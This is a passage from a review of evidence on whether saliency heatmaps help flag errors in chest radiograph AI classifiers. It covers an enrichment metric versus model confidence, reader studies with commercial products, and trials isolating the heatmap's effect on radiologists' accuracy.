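The largest direct test of heatmaps as warnings is the November 2026 study by Chapagai and colleagues. They trained a DenseNet-121 and a vision transformer on the NIH collection, then tested both models on other NIH patients and on patients from Stanford Hospital and two hospitals in Hanoi. The 25,554 test radiographs, with up to 12 findings each, gave 303,768 decisions per model. A finding counted as "flagged" if the model's score exceeded a threshold chosen at the NIH. Between 47% and 66% of flags were false positives, depending on the model and the hospital, so a reliable warning would have been very useful.

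To test the maps at this scale, the researchers measured each map's plausibility by its enrichment, the share of its attribution inside the chest divided by the chest's share of the image. A program outlined the lungs and heart and drew a slightly larger region around them, which counted as the chest. If that region covers 50% of the radiograph and contains 80% of the attribution, enrichment is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6. A map spread evenly over the image scores 1, and a map mostly on the shoulders or the edge of the film scores less. Dividing by the chest's share makes scores comparable between hospitals, because some frame the chest more tightly than others.

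The alternative was the model's own confidence, measured by how far the score z lay above the threshold. The researchers call this the margin.

They judged both numbers by an AUROC for error detection. It has the same form as the AUROC for pneumonia, but it measures how often a randomly chosen correct flag has a higher number than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 means the number can't separate correct flags from wrong ones.

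| Model | Hospital | Flags | Wrong flags | Margin | Enrichment |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DenseNet-121 | NIH | 9,296 | 5,908 | 0.646 | 0.484 |
| DenseNet-121 | Stanford | 480 | 226 | 0.607 | 0.487 |
| DenseNet-121 | Hanoi | 1,160 | 656 | 0.685 | 0.618 |
| Vision transformer | NIH | 9,603 | 6,267 | 0.660 | 0.524 |
| Vision transformer | Stanford | 679 | 330 | 0.656 | 0.536 |
| Vision transformer | Hanoi | 1,502 | 946 | 0.681 | 0.522 |

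The NIH rows cover half of the test patients because the researchers used the other half to build a combined error detector. Confidence was only modestly useful for spotting errors, but it did better than enrichment in every row. In Hanoi, keeping only the half of DenseNet-121's flags with the largest margins would have reduced the share of false flags from 57% to 42%. Keeping the half with the highest enrichment would have reduced it only to 50%. At the NIH, choosing by enrichment was slightly worse than keeping every flag.

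Adding enrichment to confidence helped little, if at all, for flagged findings. The researchers tested this with a detector that combined the margin with a check on whether the model scored the radiograph and its mirror image similarly. They fitted the detector at the NIH with and without enrichment, then applied both versions at all three sites. The largest gain from enrichment for flagged findings was 0.005, and the confidence intervals rule out a gain above 0.011 for either model at any site.

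### Why the relation reversed in Hanoi

For DenseNet-121 in Hanoi, adding enrichment lowered the combined detector's AUROC from 0.669 to 0.646. At the NIH, where the detector was trained, flags with more concentrated maps were slightly more likely to be wrong after accounting for confidence, so the detector learned to rate them as slightly less reliable. In Hanoi they were more likely to be right, so that adjustment was in the wrong direction. The reversal also occurred with methods other than Grad-CAM. On smaller samples, the AUROC of enrichment computed from LIME rose from 0.496 at the NIH to 0.600 in Hanoi, and that of enrichment computed from SHAP rose from 0.454 to 0.556.

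Much of the difference probably comes from the mix of findings. In Hanoi, the median enrichment was 1.94 for flags of an enlarged heart but 1.33 for flags of infiltration. The network flagged infiltration on 195 radiographs, but only 58 had it, so at least 70% of those flags were wrong. A rule that favours concentrated maps will reject many of these flags because they are for infiltration, without separating right flags from wrong ones for any one finding. When the researchers looked at each finding separately, DenseNet-121's enrichment did better than chance in only 3 of 20 combinations of finding and hospital, compared with 14 for the margin. The transformer's enrichment never did better than chance.

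Refitting the detector with labelled cases from Hanoi corrected the direction of the rule, but the gain for flagged findings was 0.009, too small to distinguish from zero.

### Why a confident false positive can have a plausible map

The DenseNet-121 map distributes the model's score across the image, so a confident false positive comes with a lot of evidence, usually in the chest. Maps for correct and wrong flags were similarly concentrated on the chest, with median enrichment between 1.55 and 1.67 at every hospital. Fewer than 3% of flags had a map less concentrated on the chest than an even spread. A doctor who relied on colour over a shoulder or a marker to spot errors would therefore have missed many false alarms.

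The location of that evidence could still have given the doctor new information, since enrichment was almost unrelated to the margin for flagged findings. But enrichment failed as a warning because fluid from heart failure, a collapsed lobe and an infection can all provide strong evidence for pneumonia in the same part of the lung.

Zain, Mahamud and colleagues (2026) found a similar result with a stricter definition of plausibility, based on the boxes that radiologists had drawn around abnormalities rather than the whole chest. In *Do deep chest X-ray classifiers explain where they look?*, they examined 1,528 Integrated Gradients maps from three models, using radiographs from the same Vietnamese collection. When a model named the wrong disease, its map still concentrated on real abnormalities more than expected by chance.

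Newer models that answer in text can fail in the same way. *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), written by the developer of a model that drafts radiology reports, states that the model can attend to the right region of a chest radiograph and still answer wrongly.

There is some evidence that a heatmap can reveal a wrong prediction. *Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty and Entropy-Thresholded Selective Prediction* (2026) reports that maps for brain tumours on MRI tended to scatter or shift away from the tumour when the model was wrong. The paper bases this on visual inspection and doesn't measure how often the pattern would mislead. The same cases had high uncertainty scores, which the system already used to set them aside, so the maps may have added nothing.

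### What enrichment leaves out

Enrichment treats the whole chest as one region. A map that highlights the left lung gets the same score as one that highlights the right, even if the only opacity is on the right, and a radiologist would notice the difference immediately. Chapagai and colleagues tested no readers, so their study doesn't show how much a radiologist would gain from details the score doesn't capture. Another statistic, such as how much Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP disagree, might work better.

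The NIH labels are another weakness, because a program extracted them from written reports. Some of the NIH flags counted as wrong probably marked real disease that the labels missed, so their heatmaps would look like those of correct flags. This could hide a true difference between correct and wrong flags, but it can't explain the results at Stanford or in Hanoi, where several radiologists had agreed on each label. However, the Stanford sample had few cases of some findings, including only 19 of pneumonia.

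### Missed findings

A heatmap might also reveal disease that the model failed to report. In Hanoi, DenseNet-121 flagged pneumonia on only 26 radiographs, although 246 showed it, so it missed at least 220 cases. But software that displays a map only for reported findings would have given the doctor no pneumonia map for those cases.

The hidden maps did contain some information. For unflagged findings, DenseNet-121's enrichment had an error-detection AUROC of 0.351 at the NIH, 0.300 at Stanford and 0.221 in Hanoi. Values below 0.5 mean that maps for missed disease were more concentrated on the chest than maps for patients without the finding. In many of these misses, the evidence was strong but fell just short of the threshold. Zain and colleagues found something similar for the only transformer among their three models, which they classed as "attentive" to the disease in 51.4% of its misses.

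The margin already identifies most near misses. If enrichment were read in the opposite direction, the Hanoi figure would be 0.779, still below the margin's 0.842. With the detector fitted at the NIH, enrichment improved the detection of missed findings by at most 0.008. After the researchers refitted the detector with local labels, enrichment added 0.030 for DenseNet-121 and 0.052 for the transformer at Stanford, and 0.024 for DenseNet-121 in Hanoi.

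These are the clearest gains in the study, but a hospital would need its own labelled cases to obtain them. Chapagai and colleagues argue that it should use those cases to adjust the model's thresholds and confidence scores instead. With the NIH threshold, DenseNet-121 detected only about 1 of the 121 cases of pulmonary oedema at Stanford, although it usually scored patients with oedema higher than those without it (AUROC 0.83).

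## Do doctors read chest radiographs better with AI that shows heatmaps than without AI?

Doctors often find more disease on chest radiographs with AI, but the measured gain for pneumonia is small, and a large 2026 study found no overall gain in accuracy. Studies that compare unaided reading with reading helped by both AI and its heatmap can't show whether the heatmap caused any improvement.

### A small gain for pneumonia, a large one for pneumothorax

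Ahn, Kalra and colleagues reported results for pneumonia separately in a study published in *JAMA Network Open* in August 2022. According to Morton (2022), in *AI improves chest x-ray interpretation in real-world study*, six readers interpreted 497 frontal radiographs of adults in two sessions, one with Lunit INSIGHT CXR 3 and one without. Two were fully trained radiologists (attendings), two were fellows in chest radiology and two were residents, who are still in training. The software could display its output as a colour heatmap, a greyscale contour map, both combined or a single-colour map. Two chest radiologists supplied the reference answers. Radiology Business' *AI speeds, improves chest X-ray interpretations* reports that the software's manufacturer supported the study and employed its lead author.

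The table gives the sensitivity for each of the four findings.

| Finding | Readers unaided | Readers with AI | AI alone |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Pneumonia | 67.3% | 71.9% | 88.7% |
| Lung nodule | 56.7% | 62.9% | 82.5% |
| Fluid around the lung | 88.9% | 89.5% | 87.2% |
| Pneumothorax | 79.2% | 96.5% | 100% |

The radiographs contained 195 pneumonias, so the average reader found about nine more with AI than without it. Specificity did not change significantly for any of the four findings. Reading time for all four findings together fell from 40.8 to 36.9 seconds per radiograph, but neither attending became faster.

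The gain in sensitivity doesn't prove that readers became better at telling pneumonia from other conditions. Readers can also find more pneumonia by diagnosing it more readily, which produces some false alarms. AUROC accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, and HospiMedica's *AI-Aided Interpretation of Chest X-Ray Improves Reader Performance and Efficiency* (2022) reports significant gains in AUROC only for pneumothorax and nodules.

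The readers also disregarded many of the software's pneumonia findings. The software detected 173 of the 195 cases, but the average reader using it reported about 140, so that reader must have left out at least 33 cases the software had detected.

Part of the reason may be that the software and the readers defined pneumonia differently. The software's pneumonia label covered both airspace opacities, where something fills the alveoli, and interstitial opacities, where the tissue around the alveoli thickens. The readers and the reference radiologists counted only the classic airspace pattern. Ahn and colleagues think this mismatch lowered the software's specificity, and Radiology Business quotes them as saying that all the readers rejected its false positives. But readers who learn to distrust a product's pneumonia marks may also reject correct ones.

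For pneumothorax, readers aided by the software came close to its perfect score, probably because a pneumothorax often has a thin visible edge that readers can check once the overlay shows them where it is. An overlay on a white patch of lung is less decisive, because readers still have to work out what the patch is.

### Faster reading without better accuracy

Lemke and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich reported a less favourable result in *Academic Radiology* in 2026. Five radiologists with one to six years of experience read 1,861 radiographs from 1,200 consecutive patients. According to EMJ's *AI Speeds Chest X-Ray Reading Without Improving Accuracy*, each radiologist read them once without AI and once with each of four commercial products, with 14 days between sessions. They looked for infiltrates, fluid around the lung, pneumothorax, nodules, and masses in the middle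 of the chest.

None of the products consistently improved accuracy. For fluid and nodules, several combinations of radiologist and product were less accurate than the radiologist alone because false positives increased. Three of the five radiologists read faster with AI, by a median of 6 to 17 seconds per case.

Four of the five also felt more confident with AI, although they were no more accurate overall. Some asked senior colleagues for help less often when using certain products. That saves the senior doctors time, but it also means fewer checks on the AI's mistakes. Lemke and colleagues warn of over-reliance because a faster, more confident reader may accept a false finding she would otherwise have questioned.

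The reference standard may have hidden some of the AI's benefit. The researchers relied on the final clinical reports, supplemented by CT when available. If the AI helped a radiologist notice a faint opacity that the original report had missed, and the patient had no CT, the researchers would have counted the correct answer as a false positive. Such cases are unlikely to explain every extra false positive.

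Other research on commercial software has been more positive. AuntMinnie's *AI improves x-ray reads for rads with varying experience* reports a retrospective study of Gleamer's ChestView by Bennani and colleagues. Sensitivity rose for chest radiologists, general radiologists and residents, and the researchers concluded that this need not reduce specificity. Some of the researchers were consultants to Gleamer. Because manufacturers had ties to both this study and the one by Ahn and colleagues, the results should be confirmed independently.

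The difference from the Munich results could also come from the patients, the products or the readers. Lemke and colleagues included unselected patients, whereas Ahn and colleagues used a set in which most radiographs showed one of the four target findings. Not all commercial products draw heatmaps, and current versions of ChestView draw boxes. The two sets of results are therefore better evidence about AI assistance in general than about any one kind of overlay.

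### Pneumonia maps in two emergency departments

Researchers at the University of California San Diego built an overlay specifically for pneumonia, a supervised localization map, and showed it to doctors during the first wave of COVID-19. In *Augmenting Interpretation of Chest Radiographs With Deep Learning Probability Maps*, Hurt, Yen and colleagues (2020) trained a U-Net, a network that gives a probability for every pixel, on 22,000 radiographs from the RSNA collection. They replaced each radiologist's box with an ellipse of the same width and height so that the network would not learn from the boxes' corners to colour tissue outside the lungs.

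The colours followed a fixed scale from 0 to 100%, so doctors could see when a region's probability was low. They still shouldn't have read the percentages as the patient's chance of having pneumonia, because the best cutoff for classifying a whole radiograph was only 0.08. The researchers applied that cutoff to the highest average probability of any suspicious region.

On 3,684 other radiographs, the network reached an AUROC of 0.854 for pneumonia. Its regions overlapped the ellipses with an average IoU of 0.46, and nearly all of its positive marks fell on the lungs. When it wrongly reported pneumonia, it tended to highlight opacities that could pass for pneumonia, so its false alarms would have looked plausible too. Hurt and colleagues tested the model without readers. In a later paper, *Radiologist-supervised Transfer Learning*, Hurt, Rubel and colleagues aimed to improve localization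 and predict how patients with COVID-19 would fare, and did not set out to test aided reading either.

The evidence about doctors comes from a survey. Carlile, Hurt and colleagues (2020), in *Deployment of artificial intelligence for radiographic diagnosis of COVID-19 pneumonia*, describe how the university's two emergency departments began using the heatmaps on 25 March 2020. The software placed each map next to the ordinary radiograph, usually within about four minutes. The map was the AI's only output. The designers left out an overall score because they wanted doctors to weigh the map together with the patient's other signs.

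Over one month, 45 emergency physicians answered questions about 202 radiographs. For 41 of them (20%), they said that the overlay had contributed to their decisions. They could name more than one kind of decision:

| Decision to which the overlay contributed | Number of the 41 radiographs |
|---|---:|
| Treatment plan | 12 |
| Further tests | 11 |
| Time spent in the department | 11 |
| Final diagnosis | 6 |
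| Admission or discharge | 4 |
| Other | 9 |

Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) describe this deployment differently in their review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* They state that the physicians saw Grad-CAM heatmaps and did not change their diagnoses. They rate the study as having a low risk of bias and cite it as evidence that such explanations may not affect doctors' behaviour in practice.

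The original paper supports neither statement. The maps came from a network trained on boxes drawn by radiologists, not from Grad-CAM. The survey did not compare diagnoses before and after doctors saw the map, so it could not show that the diagnoses stayed the same. In six cases, doctors said the map had contributed to the final diagnosis, which may mean it changed the diagnosis or only supported one they had already made.

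The deployment doesn't show that the maps improved care, either, because Carlile and colleagues had no comparison group and did not measure accuracy. Doctors could decline to answer, so enthusiasts or critics may have replied more often than others. Several physicians reported that the map had prompted them to order a COVID-19 test that came back positive, and several said they had noticed a faint consolidation only because of the map. These anecdotes show how a map could help, but the researchers didn't count the cases in which one misled someone. They describe their study as a source of hypotheses for a randomized trial.

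### When the AI knows more than its user

Two studies of other diseases show that it can be hard to pass the AI's advantage on to a doctor. *CheXaid* (Rajpurkar, O'Connell and colleagues, 2020) tested AI assistance for diagnosing tuberculosis in patients with HIV. Thirteen South African physicians, including hospital doctors and general practitioners, read cases from a test set of 114 patients. When assisted, they saw a visual explanation and a prediction on a five-step scale from very unlikely to very likely. Laboratory tests supplied the correct diagnoses.

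| | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Physicians unaided | 60% | 70% | 52% |
| Physicians with AI | 65% | 73% | 61% |
| AI alone | 79% | 67% | 87% |

The AI was 19 percentage points more accurate than the physicians were without it, and using it raised their accuracy by 5 points. The researchers suggest that the physicians didn't improve more because they distrusted the AI, because they were too sure of their own answers, or because the five-step scale made borderline predictions hard to use.

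Another possible reason is that the overlay could not show everything the AI used. Besides the radiograph, the AI took in eight clinical facts, including blood counts, temperature and oxygen level. Without them, its accuracy fell to 61%, about the same as the unaided physicians', so much of its advantage depended on those facts. The physicians had the same facts, but the overlay could not show how to weigh them.

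The second study, *Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax* (Nakamura, Wada and colleagues, 2026), tested Fujifilm's CXR-AID with six intensive care doctors in Tokyo, using CT as the reference. The software's heatmap can highlight nodules, consolidation and pneumothorax but doesn't label them, so the doctor has to identify the abnormality.

With the heatmap, the three residents' sensitivity rose from 46.8% to 57.3% overall, and from 71.4% to 88.9% for pneumothoraces large enough that they might need a drain. Their overall specificity hardly changed. The three experts' sensitivity did not rise significantly, but their specificity rose from 90.9% to 95.6%. The heatmap seems to have helped residents find disease they had overlooked and helped experts drop some false alarms. With only three doctors in each group, though, one unusual reader could have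 skewed either result.

### Order and memory

A second look at each radiograph could also explain the Tokyo study's result. The doctors recorded an unaided answer for each radiograph, then immediately looked at it again with the heatmap and recorded a final answer. Some people would correct mistakes on a second look even without AI, and the study had no condition in which doctors looked twice without the heatmap. The design can also make the heatmap seem less helpful than it is, because a doctor who has just recorded an answer may be reluctant to change it.

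This sequential design is still useful because it resembles how some doctors use the software at work, for example by scrolling from the original radiograph to a heatmap on a separate image. It also lets researchers see which answers changed after the overlay appeared. *AI outperforms physicians for interpreting chest x-rays* (Ridley, 2019) reports an early study in which 15 physicians performed better after using AI as a second reader in this way.

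Researchers can leave days or weeks between the readings with and without AI, a gap called a washout period, so that readers forget the cases. But a washout doesn't remove the effect of order if the unaided session always comes first. *The Added Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Physicians' Performance*, a review of studies on CT and chest X-rays, describes 19 studies in which readers worked without AI first and with it after a washout. By the session with AI, those readers may have become more practised with the viewing software or the type of case.

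In the competition *Deep Learning for Chest X-ray Diagnosis*, 111 radiologists read 50 radiographs without AI and then 50 different ones with it. Their average score rose from 597 to 619, and their time fell from about 66 to 39 seconds per radiograph. The AI may have caused some of these changes, but practice, hurry or an easier second set may also have contributed. The time saved was about seven times what Ahn and colleagues found, which suggests that the AI was not the only cause.

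In a randomized crossover design, each reader reads both with and without AI, in random order, so practice helps both conditions about equally. *Added Value of Deep Learning-based Detection System for Multiple Major Findings* (2021) used this design because earlier sequential studies might have been biased by order or memory.

The effect of memory is harder to remove. A reader who recognises a radiograph may repeat her earlier answer, or find a nodule without AI because she remembers the AI marking it. Both make the two conditions look more alike and can hide a real effect of the AI. Lemke and colleagues' radiologists read the same cases under five conditions, so they had more chances to remember an unusual image, although the researchers shuffled the order and few people could remember most of 1,200 patients. If the session with AI always comes last, memory can instead exaggerate the benefit,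 because the reader has had an extra chance to think about difficult cases.

### The mix of patients

Researchers often include a far higher proportion of radiographs showing disease than a hospital would normally see, because a study with few pneumonias can't measure sensitivity precisely. In the study by Ahn and colleagues, 351 of the 497 radiographs (71%) showed at least one target finding. The Tokyo researchers also gave each doctor a set with extra pneumothoraces.

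This matters because the share of the AI's marks that are right depends on how common the disease is. The San Diego network had a sensitivity of 82.8% and a specificity of 72.6% in a test set where about 23% of patients had pneumonia, and 48% of its positive results were right. Suppose it had the same sensitivity and specificity in a group of 1,000 patients, 50 of whom had pneumonia. It would flag about 41 of those 50 but also about 260 of the other 950, so only 14% of its positive results would be right.

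A reader who accepts most of the AI's marks will therefore do much better in an enriched study than in an ordinary clinic, even if neither she nor the software has changed. Readers may also come to expect disease when many of the radiographs show it, and report faint opacities more readily, or start to ignore the AI's alarms in a clinic where most of them are false.

A reader study's results also depend on which patients without pneumonia it includes. Hurt and colleagues' network distinguished pneumonia from normal radiographs with an AUROC of 0.944, but from radiographs showing other abnormalities with an AUROC of 0.788. If every patient without pneumonia in a study has a normal radiograph, the AI, and probably the doctors using it, will look better than they would among older patients with heart failure or scarred lungs. AuntMinnie's *Radiologists outperform chest x-ray AI* shows a patient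 with scarring in both lungs that all four AI products in one study mistook for airspace disease.

### The readers' experience

Less experienced readers have more room to improve, so a study of junior doctors may show a benefit that specialists would not get. Rudolph, Huemmer and colleagues (2024) tested an AI system with overlays on emergency radiographs, where the findings included suspected pneumonia. They concluded that it was an excellent aid for doctors outside radiology, but the gains for radiology residents were smaller and mostly not significant. Gleamer's reader study also found that detection of consolidation improved more for emergency physicians than for radiologists.

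Experience doesn't always predict who benefits. In the study by Ahn and colleagues, readers at every level became more sensitive. In the Tokyo study, experts gained specificity but residents did not. The Munich radiologists had at most six years of experience and still showed no overall gain in accuracy. The AI's accuracy also matters. A doctor who is less accurate than the software can improve by copying it, but an expert can improve only by recognising when the software is right and she is wrong.

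A more accurate reading does not necessarily change what happens to the patient. Healio's *Artificial intelligence improves detection during chest X-ray interpretation* (2024) reports a study in which doctors outside radiology detected lung lesions more accurately with AI, but their clinical decisions did not differ with and without it.

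## What does the heatmap add to the AI's answer?

A 2024 trial isolated the heatmap's effect by giving 113 American radiologists the same AI scores for lung lesions and showing heatmaps to only some of them. Those who saw heatmaps raised fewer false alarms but found no more lesions. Other studies that isolated the effect of a visual mark have had mixed results. Most had few readers, and none focused on pneumonia.

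### Fewer false alarms, but no more lesions found

In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) tested radiologists online who had an average of 13.5 years' experience. Each radiologist judged whether the same 50 radiographs from CheXpert showed at least one lung lesion, and seven of them did. Lung lesions are often small and easy to overlook, unlike a pneumonia that whitens much of a lobe.

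The AI's answer was a score from 0 to 100. Lower scores meant a lesion was more likely, the reverse of most commercial scores. Zero meant a lesion was almost certain, and any score below 90 meant the AI suspected one. The researchers randomly assigned the radiologists to see either the score alone or the score with a Grad-CAM heatmap. They warned both groups that the AI could make mistakes but did not disclose its accuracy. After exclusions, the score-only group had 61 radiologists and the heatmap group had 52.

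According to the supplement to the preprint of *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024), the AI alone was right on 45 of the 50 radiographs. It missed two of the seven lesions and raised false alarms on three of the 43 other radiographs.

| | AI alone | Radiologists with score | Radiologists with score and heatmap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Balanced accuracy | 82.2% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
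| Sensitivity | 71.4% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Specificity | 93.0% | 67.8% | 77.2% |

The radiologists' specificity is calculated from the other two rows (with the score alone, 2 × 79.1 − 90.4 = 67.8%). The heatmap group's balanced accuracy was 4.7 points higher than the score-only group's (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 8.3), and all of that gain came from specificity. On the 43 radiographs without a lesion, the average radiologist raised about 14 false alarms with the score alone and about 10 with the heatmap. Both groups took between 10 and 11 seconds per radiograph.

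The radiologists who saw heatmaps had 3.5 more years of experience on average, but adjusting for experience hardly changed the gain. The evidence for the gain was weaker under other rules for excluding participants. When the researchers excluded only the one radiologist who had given the same answer for every image, the gain was 4.0 points and no longer statistically significant.

Even with heatmaps, the radiologists reported lesions on almost a quarter of the radiographs that had none. Senoner and colleagues think the radiologists were cautious because missing a lesion is worse than raising a false alarm. Radiologists this cautious have a lot to gain from agreeing with an AI that correctly clears 40 of 43 radiographs. Those who raise fewer false alarms in their daily work would probably gain less.

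The trial had no unaided group because the researchers wanted as many radiologists as possible in the two groups they compared. It therefore measures what the heatmap added to the score, but not whether radiologists read better with this AI than without it.

### Where the gain came from

All the radiologists read the same images, so we can work out roughly which ones produced the gain. The AI was right on 45 images, 40 without a lesion and five with one. Radiologists agreed with it on 72.4% of these images with the score alone and 82.1% with the heatmap, an average of 4.4 more images per radiologist.

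At least 3.7 of those 4.4 images must have been radiographs that the AI had correctly cleared. The average radiologist in each group found 6.3 of the seven lesions. The AI had reported five of the seven, so the average radiologist found between 4.3 and 5 of the lesions it reported. Better agreement about lesions can therefore explain at most 0.7 of the 4.4 images.

The heatmaps were much less useful for rejecting the AI's false alarms. Radiologists in the heatmap group overruled an average of 2.5 of the AI's five mistakes. At least 1.3 of those were lesions the AI had missed, so on average they rejected at most 1.2 of its three false alarms.

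Commercial software such as Lunit's displays a heatmap only when the AI reports a finding. Senoner and colleagues describe no such cutoff. If a product shows no heatmap when the AI reports no finding, its users may get little of the benefit that the trial measured.

It isn't obvious how a heatmap helps when there is no lesion to mark. A radiologist who suspects that a faint spot is a lesion may dismiss it because the map shows no colour there. That would be justified only if the maps usually colour real lesions, and these maps may not have done so reliably. The preprint's supplement describes the network as an already trained DenseNet-121 covering the same ten findings as the Stanford comparison of heatmaps with radiologists. In that comparison, Grad-CAM located lung lesions far less accurately than radiologists did.

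Alternatively, the heatmap may have made the AI seem more trustworthy, so radiologists accepted its scores more readily regardless of which area it highlighted. The trial can't distinguish between these explanations, because the researchers didn't record why radiologists changed their minds or where they looked. But if the heatmap did increase trust in the AI, radiologists should also have agreed more often with its mistakes.

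### When more agreement is worth having

Radiologists did overrule fewer of the AI's mistakes when they saw heatmaps.

| | Score alone | Score and heatmap | Change in points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Followed the AI when it was right | 72.4% | 82.1% | +9.7 |
| Overruled the AI when it was wrong | 57.7% | 50.8% | −6.9 |

Whether this is a good trade depends on how often the AI is right. Call that share a. On a yes-or-no question, a radiologist is correct when she follows a right answer or overrules a wrong one. Her plain accuracy, in per cent, is therefore 72.4a + 57.7(1 − a) with the score alone and 82.1a + 50.8(1 − a) with the heatmap. Subtracting the first from the second gives the effect of the heatmap:

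9.7a − 6.9(1 − a) = 16.6a − 6.9

This is positive when a is greater than 6.9/16.6, or about 0.42.

| Share of cases in which the AI is right | Change in plain accuracy, in points |
|---:|---:|
| 90% | +8.0 |
| 70% | +4.7 |
| 50% | +1.4 |
| 30% | −1.9 |

The AI in the trial was right on 90% of the images, so the heatmap raised overall accuracy by 8.0 points, from 70.9% to 79.0%. On these figures, the heatmap improves overall accuracy with any AI worth using, because it would lower accuracy only if the AI were right less than 42% of the time. That is worse than a coin toss on a yes-or-no question.

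The figure for overruling is uncertain, however. Senoner and colleagues tested the rise in following correct answers (P = 0.001), but they report no test of the fall in overruling wrong ones. Their preregistered hypotheses covered only the rise. The fall is also based on only five images, and the average radiologist overruled the AI on 2.9 of them in one group and 2.5 in the other. By a rough calculation that treats every answer as independent, the 6.9-point difference has a standard error of about 4 points, so it could be due to chance.

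If the heatmap doesn't actually change how often radiologists overrule the AI, it helps at any level of AI accuracy. If it actually reduces overruling by twice the measured amount, it helps only when the AI is right in more than about 59% of cases. Many models would be that accurate across all their cases, but not necessarily among the cases they flag.

The models in Chapagai and colleagues' study were right about only 34% to 53% of the findings they flagged. Applying the measured rates to those flags gives a range from a loss of 1.3 points to a gain of 1.9 points. This is only an illustration, because most of the benefit in Senoner and colleagues' trial came from radiographs the AI had cleared, and the rates for flagged ones may be quite different.

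The rates may also change with the AI's accuracy. A radiologist who sees the AI make several obvious mistakes will probably trust it less, with or without a heatmap, while one who has seen it be right many times may stop checking. The formula assumes that she behaves the same way in both cases. It also counts a missed lesion and a false alarm as equally bad, which doctors would not generally accept for a possible cancer.

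### Why factory workers caught more of the AI's mistakes

Senoner and colleagues had expected heatmaps to help experts overrule wrong answers. This happened in their other experiment, in which 48 workers at a Siemens factory in Switzerland checked 200 photographs of circuit boards for defects. Workers who saw heatmaps overruled 96.9% of the AI's mistakes, compared with 86.4% for those who saw only its score. Their balanced accuracy was also higher, at 96.3% compared with 88.6%.

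Workers could easily check a heatmap of a circuit board because the screen also showed a photograph of a faultless board, and all faultless boards of a given type look the same. If the colour lay over a component that matched the photograph, the worker could dismiss the warning. Unlike Grad-CAM heatmaps, these marked places where a board differed from faultless ones.

Radiologists have no such reference picture, because healthy chests differ too much from one another. According to the preprint, this is why a further experiment with people who had no special training used circuit boards instead of radiographs. Senoner and colleagues attribute the success of heatmaps partly to experts overruling more of the AI's mistakes. That explanation fits the factory workers, but the radiologists' results suggest the opposite.

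### Arrows and boxes placed by people

Researchers can also add a hand-placed mark to the AI's answer instead of a heatmap. This avoids the errors of heatmap methods, so it tests how much readers gain from a correctly placed mark.

Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, tested 106 radiologists and 117 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, all from the United States or Canada. Each participant reviewed eight cases. Each case included a radiograph, a short clinical history and advice, which gave written findings and a diagnosis. In a random half of the cases, arrows on the radiograph pointed to the area the diagnosis was based on. A radiologist on the team placed the arrows and wrote the advice, which was always correct. Some participants were told that the advice came from an AI, and others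 that it came from an experienced radiologist.

The researchers analysed six of the cases, because one radiograph was normal and had no abnormality for an arrow to mark, and a technical fault removed the arrows from another. Arrows raised the accuracy of the non-radiologist physicians by 5.7 points (p = 0.042). The radiologists' accuracy rose by 3.4 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.120).

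This doesn't prove that arrows help other physicians more than they help radiologists. The researchers' statistical model had no term to test that difference, and they recruited fewer people than planned. Radiologists also had less room to improve. When the advice was labelled as coming from an AI and included arrows, radiologists got 94.6% of the cases right and other physicians got 86.8%. On the hardest case, the arrows seemed to help radiologists considerably too.

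Arrows may have helped physicians less when they thought the advice came from an AI. The odds of a correct answer were 2.3 times as high with arrows as without when the advice was labelled as a radiologist's, but only about 1.3 times as high (2.30 × 0.57 in the same statistical model) when it was labelled as an AI's. This difference could be due to chance (p = 0.139), but the lower figure is the relevant one for AI software.

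A more basic problem is that the experiment counted any agreement with the advice as accuracy. Physicians diagnosed each case by stating whether they agreed with the advice, which was always correct. Arrows that simply made physicians more compliant would therefore have produced the same result as arrows that helped them see the disease. In the formula above, the experiment covers only a = 1.

In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023), radiologists at an American hospital read the same 90 radiographs in several sessions at least a month apart and decided whether each patient needed a follow-up CT scan. Half of the patients had lung cancer. The researchers chose the supposed AI's answers, "normal" or "abnormal", and made 12 of them wrong. In one session the radiologists received only these answers. In another, a box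 also marked the suspicious region whenever the answer was "abnormal".

With boxes, the five radiologists in the analysis recommended a scan for more of the cancers that the sham AI had correctly called abnormal. They also made fewer errors when it was wrong:

| Sham AI's mistake | Radiologists' errors without boxes | Radiologists' errors with boxes | P value |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Called a cancer normal (4 cases) | 33.0% | 20.7% | 0.04 |
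| Called a healthy patient abnormal (8 cases) | 86.0% | 80.5% | 0.19 |

This looks like the opposite of what Senoner and colleagues found, but the first row is puzzling because boxes appeared only when the answer was "abnormal", so the four missed cancers never had one. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that boxes on other radiographs saved the radiologists effort, which left them more attention for those without a box. Practice or memory is at least as likely to have helped, because the session with boxes always came last, when the radiologists were seeing each image for the fourth time. The comparison also rests on only 20 readings per session, since there were five readers and four cancers.

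### Smaller studies of computed maps

Wollek and colleagues, whose attention-based maps were more faithful than Grad-CAM for pneumothorax, also tested whether the maps helped readers. One experienced radiologist and two residents read 160 radiographs, 110 of which showed a pneumothorax. They answered once after seeing the model's prediction and again after also seeing a map.

The maps made very little difference. Sensitivity rose from 64% to 65%, or from 211 to 216 correct answers out of 330, and specificity stayed at 84%. Grad-CAM maps brought no improvement. With the attention-based maps, sensitivity rose from 61% to 64%, only three more correct answers out of 135. The overall figures also include some radiographs with artificial maps, either drawn from the true outline of the pneumothorax or filled with random patterns.

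The model was right on 90 of these 160 radiographs. Based on the rates in Senoner and colleagues' trial, the expected gain in plain accuracy with an AI of that accuracy is 2.4 points, but the actual gain was 1.0. Three readers are too few to show whether the difference is due to chance. The readers also recorded a first answer before seeing the map, which may have reduced the effect, as it may have in the Tokyo study.

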